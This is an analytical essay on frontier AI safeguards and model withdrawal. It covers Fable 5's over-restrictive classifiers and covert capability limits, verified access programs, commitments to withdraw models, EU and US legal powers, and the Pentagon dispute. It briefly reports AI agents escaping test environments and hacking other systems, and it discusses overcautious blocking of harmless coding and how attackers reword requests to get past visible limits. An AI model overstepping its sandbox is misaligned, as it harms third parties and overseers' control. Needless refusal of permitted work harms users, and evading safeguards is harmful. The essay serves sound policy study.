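Anthropic didn't say how many more false alarms the new classifier causes in routine coding. Users had found the model too restrictive before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

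According to the system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. These rates are little help in judging the programmers' complaints, because the test covered the usage policy's 16 areas, not everyday coding, and a request that Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback presumably didn't count as a refusal.

### How Anthropic loosened the limits

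Biology had the widest safety margin. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A question about a blood test might be answered by a weaker model because the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish such questions from weapons research. The subjects do overlap. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom.

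Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts on them, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology-related requests sent to a fallback model fell by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, a newer fallback model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

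The 85% figure measures the reduction in fallbacks, but not what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes or whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad purposes).

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity limits in September with the next version of the model. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it promises about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, test whether a system can be broken into, or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

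In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Within three months of the government's order, Anthropic was offering a more capable model that would do this on request. This supports the company's view that the reported behavior was mostly routine defensive work. It also means that Anthropic spent part of the summer blocking harmless coding requests to prevent the vulnerability finding it later allowed.

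Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Like their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that gap may be due to chance, and the test may contain more security-related tasks than most programmers' work does. For customers whose work never involves security or biology, the safeguards probably make almost no difference to performance.

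### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with limits that its users weren't supposed to notice. Anthropic announced on page 13 of a 319-page system card that it would weaken the model's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building training software or designing AI chips.

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

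Willison (2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, whereas it handed hacking and biology requests to another model. Anthropic would reword the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity, or apply a small set of extra trained weights, so the user would get an answer that looked normal but was worse than the model could have given. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

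Researchers objected within hours of the release on June 9. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

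Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them in place. It now sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

### Whether hiding a limit works

Willison also reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible limit, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden limit can be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

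The point about probing is correct but incomplete. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt has failed and can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, the attacker has to work out whether the answer is any good.

But a serious competitor can do that. A well-funded laboratory would measure whether its code for training a model ran faster anyway, and it could give the same problem to another company's model and compare. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that Anthropic was thinking especially of Chinese rivals, who have both the money and the expertise for such tests. A doctoral student probably has neither. The hidden limit would therefore have worked best on the people Anthropic had least reason to fear. Its rivals also knew to look for the limit, because the company had described it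 in a public document.

The claim about false alarms is stronger. When Anthropic gave up the hidden limits, it warned that users might see more false alarms. But a false alarm does much more damage when the user isn't told about it. As an invented example, suppose a hidden limit wrongly weakens 30 answers a day and each confuses a researcher for ten hours, wasting 300 hours in total. A visible limit that wrongly blocks 3,000 requests, a hundred times as many, would waste 250 hours if each took five minutes to deal with.

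The best argument against hidden limits is that they can corrupt research. Suppose a researcher uses Fable 5 to implement two ways of training a model, and the classifier reacts to only one of them. Fable 5 writes worse code for that method, so the method performs worse and the researcher publishes the wrong conclusion. Repeating the experiment with Fable 5 wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, since the limit might apply again. Anyone testing how much the model speeds up AI research, which matters for safety, could also have underestimated the speedup.

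Anthropic's figures suggest that few projects were at risk, and the policy lasted only days. None of the critics Goldman quotes pointed to an experiment the policy had ruined, but a ruined experiment would have been hard to recognize.

Researchers also worried about paying for answers the company had deliberately made worse, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Fable 5's price was $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so an agent that wrote 20 million tokens of weakened code would have cost $1,000, and its user would also have spent time finding out why the code worked badly. The total charged for weakened answers would have been small, since 0.03% of traffic was affected, but charging full price for a product while secretly supplying a worse one is hard to defend.

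Loss of trust is a bigger problem because it affects everybody. Once a provider says that it sometimes weakens answers without telling the user, any customer who gets a poor answer can wonder whether it was deliberate. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, imagined the model quietly becoming "a bit dumb" about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had aimed the limits at the infrastructure for building large language models, so they probably wouldn't have applied to that work, but an Alzheimer's researcher would have had no way to check.

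Making the limits visible answers these three objections but not a fourth, from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while stopping others from doing the same, which would increase its lead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that a company may refuse to help its competitors and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. That seems right as a matter of ordinary commercial freedom, but it doesn't establish that the limits make AI development safer, because the strongest competitors have their own models and would lose little.

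### Verified access for security work

Security professionals often need the abilities that classifiers block. A tester, for example, may have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore relax some safeguards for customers who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI's program began with GPT-5.3-Codex. At the time, *Trusted access for cyber* warned that the company's new monitors might affect legitimate developers. The program is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak.

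| Level of access | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Individuals and organizations | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
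| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialized hacking models |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organizations for their registration details and a description of their security work. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and tight control of their API keys. A testing firm must show a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and provides evidence of recent work and public information about its services.

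This is a fairer test than Microsoft's requirement that face recognition customers have an account team, because it depends on competence instead of spending. OpenAI also states that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. It reviews Specialized applications together with the US government and sets no target time for them.

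Anthropic gives independent researchers more access than OpenAI does. Anthropic's Defense level includes its strongest models, the Mythos line. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, only Daybreak Red reduces refusals, and individuals can't apply for it.

OpenAI has also made individual access harder to keep. Since October 1, 2026, individuals have needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the right person is logging in. These requirements make it harder for a criminal to borrow or steal a verified account. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it also removed some people's Daybreak Blue access because of an error in its verification process. They had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

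OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that verified users may still run into refusals during permitted work. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain data so that it can look for abuse.

### Developers who don't qualify

A rejected applicant can still use the generally available models with their ordinary safeguards. Those models are enough for most programmers, since they can review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic also grants any lower level of access for which the applicant qualifies and lets the applicant reapply after seven days.

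Developers who sell security products face stricter rules than companies doing the same work for themselves. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access in anything that serves customers, and refers such developers to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. It will consider a service where the developer's staff use the model and hand over finished work, or a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, so a startup that wants to sell a security chatbot has to use a model with the ordinary safeguards.

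This rule makes sense because Anthropic can verify the startup but not its customers, any of whom might be a criminal. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is much lower if people receive only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert, and can't ask for an exploit. The argument is sound for patches that a company applies to its own private code, but weaker for open-source programs. A customer could scan a copy of software that thousands of other companies use, and a list of its flaws would also help an attacker.

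The rule also favors Anthropic's own products. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its vulnerability scanner, on Mythos 5 for business customers. A company with a competing scanner needs Anthropic's permission to use the same model.

Neither company's guidance for applicants gives the number of applications, the share approved or the rate of mistaken blocks. OpenAI says it expects its API safeguards to affect "only a small portion of traffic". A developer deciding whether to build on these models can't use this information to estimate how often a legitimate request will fail.

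### Access for biologists

Biologists waited longer for a similar program. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic was still setting up trusted access for them. By August it had enrolled the first participants with the US government, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said other biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to Opus-class models. In September Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply. OpenAI also offers trusted access to eligible researchers at approved organizations.

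A slow start is easier to justify in biology than in hacking, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days of an attack, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Still, the delay meant that for at least two months, most scientists working on new drugs could use Fable 5 to write their emails but had to take their research questions to a weaker model.

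## Making a commitment to withdraw believable

A provider can justify releasing a powerful model with imperfect safeguards if it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety policy, treats misuse in biology and hacking as relatively low-stakes for models sold through an API. Its reasoning is that OpenAI can undeploy a model that people are clearly misusing, which assumes that the company will do so.

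When the time comes to withdraw a model, the AI company that promised to do so has reasons not to. The model is earning money, customers have built products on it, and rivals would gladly supply those customers instead. Economists call this a commitment problem, because a company that had good reason to make the promise before release may no longer have good reason to keep it.

### A promise the provider wouldn't keep

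In an invented example, a provider needs a regulator's approval to release a model. There is a 20% chance that a serious danger will emerge after release, and the provider promises to withdraw the model if one does.

In the second stage, the danger has emerged and the provider must decide whether to withdraw the model. If it keeps selling, it makes another $100 million and expects to lose $30 million to lawsuits and bad publicity, which leaves $70 million. If it withdraws the model, it makes nothing more and owes customers $10 million. Breaking the promise is therefore worth $80 million to the provider. Continued sales would also do $300 million of harm to the public, but the provider bears only its own $30 million loss.

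The regulator can work this out in advance. Suppose the model is worth $50 million to the public if nothing goes wrong. A 20% chance of $300 million in harm costs $60 million on average, so the regulator rejects the model. If the provider were certain to withdraw, the public would instead face a 20% chance of $20 million in disruption, which costs $4 million on average, and the regulator could approve the release.

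The provider also loses from this. If its promise to withdraw were believable, it would make $50 million before any danger could emerge, then have an 80% chance of making another $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $10 million. That is $128 million on average, compared with nothing if the regulator refuses, so the provider should welcome an arrangement that changes its own choice in the second stage.

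| Arrangement | Result of selling on | Result of withdrawing | Provider's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | $70 million | −$10 million | Sell on |
| Certain fine of $75 million | −$5 million | −$10 million | Sell on |
| The same fine, and contracts in which customers waive their claims | −$5 million | $0 | Withdraw |
| Certain fine of $100 million | −$30 million | −$10 million | Withdraw |
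| Fine of $100 million with a 50% chance of enforcement | $20 million | −$10 million | Sell on |
| Law that also binds rivals, with a certain fine of $40 million | $30 million | $50 million | Withdraw |

The last row assumes that customers with nowhere else to go would wait for a repaired version, which would bring back $60 million of the lost revenue. An industry-wide rule can therefore work with a much smaller fine than a rule for a single company.

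Reputation can deter a company from breaking its promise, as a fine can. A company that plans to sell many more models may keep its word because regulators and customers would otherwise ignore its next promise. In the example, the damage from breaking the promise would have to exceed $110 million instead of $30 million. But reputation works only if outsiders can tell that the company has broken its promise, which is difficult when the promise is vague.

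### What companies have promised in writing

Most large AI companies have published a policy on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of these policies. It finds conditions for halting deployment plans in all but three, those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. These conditions mainly concern whether a company may release its next model. Far fewer customers object when a company holds back a model they have never used than when it withdraws one they already use.

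Anthropic once went further. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025, covered what would happen if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model", replace it with a less capable one, and bring the original back once the safeguards were ready. It expected this to be rare. A footnote also let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

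Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. It explained why in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

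The latest version found in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is 3.4, dated July 8, 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A released model's safeguards fall short | Interim measures, then withdrawal if they fail | No equivalent promise to withdraw |
| Reports on released models | Summaries when a model is released | A risk report every three to six months, covering all public models |
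| Emergency exercises | Promised, including for restricting access | Not among the governance commitments |
| Outside review of whether the company followed its procedures | About once a year | About once a year |

In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment, but only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risks. Both conditions apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so a model that was merely very good at hacking wouldn't trigger either.

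The first situation makes sense in terms of substitution, because when no rival has the capability, s is close to zero and holding a model back prevents the most harm. But with open-weight models only months behind, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it was already free to withdraw a model, and this statement gives others no reason to count on it doing so.

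The change has some merit, because a promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little and can do harm if regulators rely on it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone involved in developing these policies, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The author hoped instead that governments would treat company policies as a minimum for regulation. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, confirms that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anyone who relied on that commitment now has less assurance than the company originally offered.

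OpenAI's promises also depend on what its rivals release. In its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another lab had already released a similar one. Before the revision, OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

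OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to assessing and mitigating the risks of models it has already released. Mitigation could mean adding a filter as easily as withdrawing a model.

OpenAI has since started to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Delaying this training was a real sacrifice and shows that a leading company will sometimes stop work voluntarily, although no customer lost a product.

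### How easily a company can change its promise

Companies write these policies and can rewrite them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand outside review of a risk report. Still, a promise that can change this often offers little assurance about a danger that may emerge in two years.

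A company can also change a promise shortly before it would have mattered. Anthropic had said it would define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it developed models at the current level. It dropped this promise in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company then released Claude Opus 4 without meeting the earlier requirement. The outlet later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its website.

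California has made such promises more binding. Its Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, so a developer that violates its framework also breaks the law. However, the company still writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of breaking the law by promising less. Anthropic also says that where such legal requirements go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy, it addresses them in separate documents, so not every sentence of that policy is necessarily enforceable.

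A simple improvement would be to delay when any weakening of the commitment takes effect. If a company had to wait a year before relaxing a promise to withdraw, the old promise would still cover models released under it. The company could still strengthen its policy immediately.

### Contracts and documented off-switches

Contracts mostly make withdrawal cheaper for the provider. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers use contract terms and clear warnings to get customers to accept possible restrictions in advance. In the invented example, this removes the $10 million in claims, which changes the decision if the fine is $75 million but not if there is no fine. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also allowed OpenAI to leave but didn't require it to.

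A contract could also create a duty to withdraw. A provider could deposit $100 million with a trustee and forfeit it if an independent tester confirmed a specified danger and the model was still available two days later. The danger would be hard to define before anyone had seen it. If the definition was too narrow, the provider would keep its money while a new kind of attack spread, but a broad one could make it forfeit the deposit over a trivial jailbreak.

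Providers have already documented many of the steps they would need to take. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways to govern AI models while people are using them. One is an off-switch, which Ansari divides into limiting a customer's access after misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a model on a published timetable, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. The paper compares four vendors' documentation as of May 2026.

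| Vendor | Documented procedure |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its safeguards team can throttle, then suspend, then terminate a customer's access |
| OpenAI | Notice by email and on a web page before it retires a model |
| Google Vertex AI | Standard retirement procedures, plus terms for revoking access to designated models such as Claude Mythos and Fable |
| Amazon Bedrock | Standard retirement procedures, with notice and help in moving to another model |

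Ansari concludes that all four provide only part of the off-switch. The examples cover ordinary retirements and misbehaving customers much better than an emergency, and none is a procedure for shutting down a platform. The paper rates the off-switch "currently deployable", but this means only that vendors use the basic technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it.

The paper also tests each measure against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. The off-switch is adequate against two, partly effective against five, inadequate against two and irrelevant to three. Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 of the 20 measures are inadequate and none is fully adequate. The off-switch is among the inadequate ones because the state would control it and may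 not want to use it.

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rated seven of the 20 measures for readiness and gave five of them the same rating. Ansari also relied on vendors' documentation, which may describe a procedure that nobody has tried.

### Drills and audits

A rehearsal can show whether a shutdown procedure works. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI said it could quickly roll back a model worldwide, as it had done after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had tested a worldwide rollback within 12 hours, held at least one live emergency drill in the past year, and named an incident commander with staff on duty around the clock.

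Both companies described their own ability to withdraw, which doesn't show that they would be willing to. OpenAI's rollback replaced the new version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, so customers still had a model and the company presumably lost little revenue. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, so a rollback on its own computers wouldn't affect anyone else's copies.

Drills indirectly make a provider more willing to withdraw a model, because they reduce the disruption and expense of a real withdrawal. If the provider and its customers have practiced moving to a fallback model, fewer products will break and fewer customers will demand compensation. A public drill would be more convincing, with the provider switching off a model for an hour on an announced date and publishing what failed.

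Audits help outsiders find out whether a company has kept its promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether it made good decisions. It must get a fuller outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. It must also arrange one, in public or in private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and in a public review they publish their criticisms. They can't order the company to withdraw anything, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model stays on sale.

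Anthropic's own review of its first year shows what an audit can achieve. The company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. To its credit, it still lists these lapses on its website (Anthropic, 2026). After the review, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well do so, but a company that extends a deadline after missing it could also change its conditions for withdrawing a capability.

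Auditors should also check that a withdrawn system is no longer in use. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes an experimental Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's applications. Amazon abandoned the project, but a reduced version reportedly remained in limited use into 2018. Anyone can test whether a hosted model still answers public requests, but only someone with inside access can tell whether the company or a favored customer is still using it. Frimpong proposes a checklist of evidence for auditors but expects organizations to adopt it only if regulators or large buyers require it.

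### Legal powers to take a model off the market

The European Union has the most explicit power. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an official evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about danger across the EU. These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026.

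The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue". If the provider of one of the most capable models offers during those talks to reduce the risk, *Article 93* lets the Commission make the offer legally binding. This addresses the commitment problem because the company can no longer withdraw the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Providers have some protection against a hasty decision. According to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's guide to the Act, they have the procedural rights that another EU regulation gives to sellers of ordinary products. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. That is reasonable for a dispute about paperwork, but if a model is helping people attack hospitals, the authority would need to use the urgency exception to act in time.

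The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a model brings in half of a company's revenue and a fifth of the model's sales are in Europe. A 3% fine would equal about 16 weeks of those European sales. A fine alone might therefore persuade the company to accept a short withdrawal but not a permanent one, and the Commission would also need its power to restrict the model.

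There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 to remove a model. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over AI agents that escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation could lead to a request to restrict a model, but also to a fine or changes in how the companies run their tests.

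The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, before Congress or in draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

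Approval before release avoids much of the commitment problem, because the government decides before customers depend on the model. But it can't help with a danger that nobody notices until after release. Liability works in the second stage by raising the $30 million that the provider in the example expects to lose if it keeps selling. It would work best for harm that a court could trace to one model, and less well for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay.

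Governments have so far taken models off the market with laws written for other purposes. Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive wouldn't commit to withdrawing Fable 5 when officials asked, but the company switched it off within hours of being legally required to. This fits the example well, although Anthropic also doubted that the danger was real.

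A government's threat to shut down a model may also be hard to believe, because officials may hesitate when hospitals, banks and their own departments use it every day. The government's threats are more believable if the law allows smaller steps that officials would be willing to order, such as closing the model to new customers.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A customer may see the provider's power to withdraw as the danger, as the US government has with Anthropic. Their dispute began when the company asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that might endanger government systems.

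On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

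The government is right that an army can't depend on software its supplier might alter or switch off during an operation, whether out of conscience or under outside pressure. But every provider of a hosted model can do this, so the argument gives little reason to single out Anthropic. The company had also stated its two conditions openly, and a customer who knows the conditions can buy from somebody else. A supplier that says nothing and objects later would be more dangerous.

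The military could keep a provider from changing or stopping a model by running a fixed copy on its own computers. But Anthropic could then no longer carry out a promise to restrict the model. It could enforce its ban on autonomous weapons only by going to court, and might never learn of a breach.

The ruling may also discourage providers from building the controls that safety policies call for. In June, officials criticized Anthropic for not withdrawing Fable 5 quickly enough, but in the Pentagon case, the government treated the company's influence over its models as a threat. These positions are compatible if the government wants to decide for itself when a model stops. Still, a provider that builds a fast, reliable off-switch could reasonably worry that the switch will count against it in the next military contract.

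### Rights to continued access

Ordinary customers face a smaller version of the Pentagon's problem, and most have less bargaining power. Frimpong argues that an organization can lose skilled staff and confidence in its own judgment while an AI system does the work, and that neither returns when the system is withdrawn. The argument rests mainly on older research into automation, but it suggests that withdrawal becomes more disruptive the longer a model has been in use.

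One remedy is to give customers a legal right to a minimum notice period, but this could make dangerous models harder to withdraw. Suppose customers in the invented example could claim $40 million for a sudden shutdown instead of $10 million. The provider would lose $40 million by withdrawing the model but only $30 million by continuing to sell it and paying the $100 million fine, so the fine would no longer deter it from selling. A right to notice therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and customers shouldn't be able to claim compensation when the provider uses the exception in good faith.

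The provider shouldn't be the only judge of its good faith, or it could claim an emergency to get out of any inconvenient contract. An independent body could review the decision within a week or two of the model being turned off. If the reviewers found no reasonable evidence of danger, customers would get the compensation owed for an ordinary retirement without notice. The review wouldn't delay withdrawal in a real emergency, though a cautious provider might still hesitate when the danger is uncertain.

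Preserving a model's weights is less disruptive because the provider doesn't have to keep serving the model. But Anthropic's promise to keep its released models' weights doesn't give customers any right to use them, and preservation can conflict with safety. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said the company would delete a model's weights in the extreme case that it couldn't protect them well enough from theft. Both promises were in force for several months, until Anthropic replaced that version.

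Escrow would give customers more protection. In ordinary software, a supplier can leave a copy of its code with a neutral third party, which hands it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Doing the same with a hosted model's weights would mean that nobody could reliably withdraw the model. Thieves could also target each additional copy, and a customer who received one would still need expensive hardware to run it.

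It would be safer for the escrow agent to run the model, for existing customers only and with the provider's safety classifiers in place. Customers would pay for the hardware. If enough of them shared the cost, this would suit a hospital that needs another year to test a replacement, or a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment.

The contract would have to distinguish between reasons for withdrawal. If a provider retired a model to save money, left the market or had a dispute with a customer over a competitor, the agent could keep the model running. If the provider or a regulator suspended the model as dangerous, the agent would have to stop running it until an independent tester cleared it. This would probably not be enough for the Pentagon, because someone outside the military could still switch the model off.
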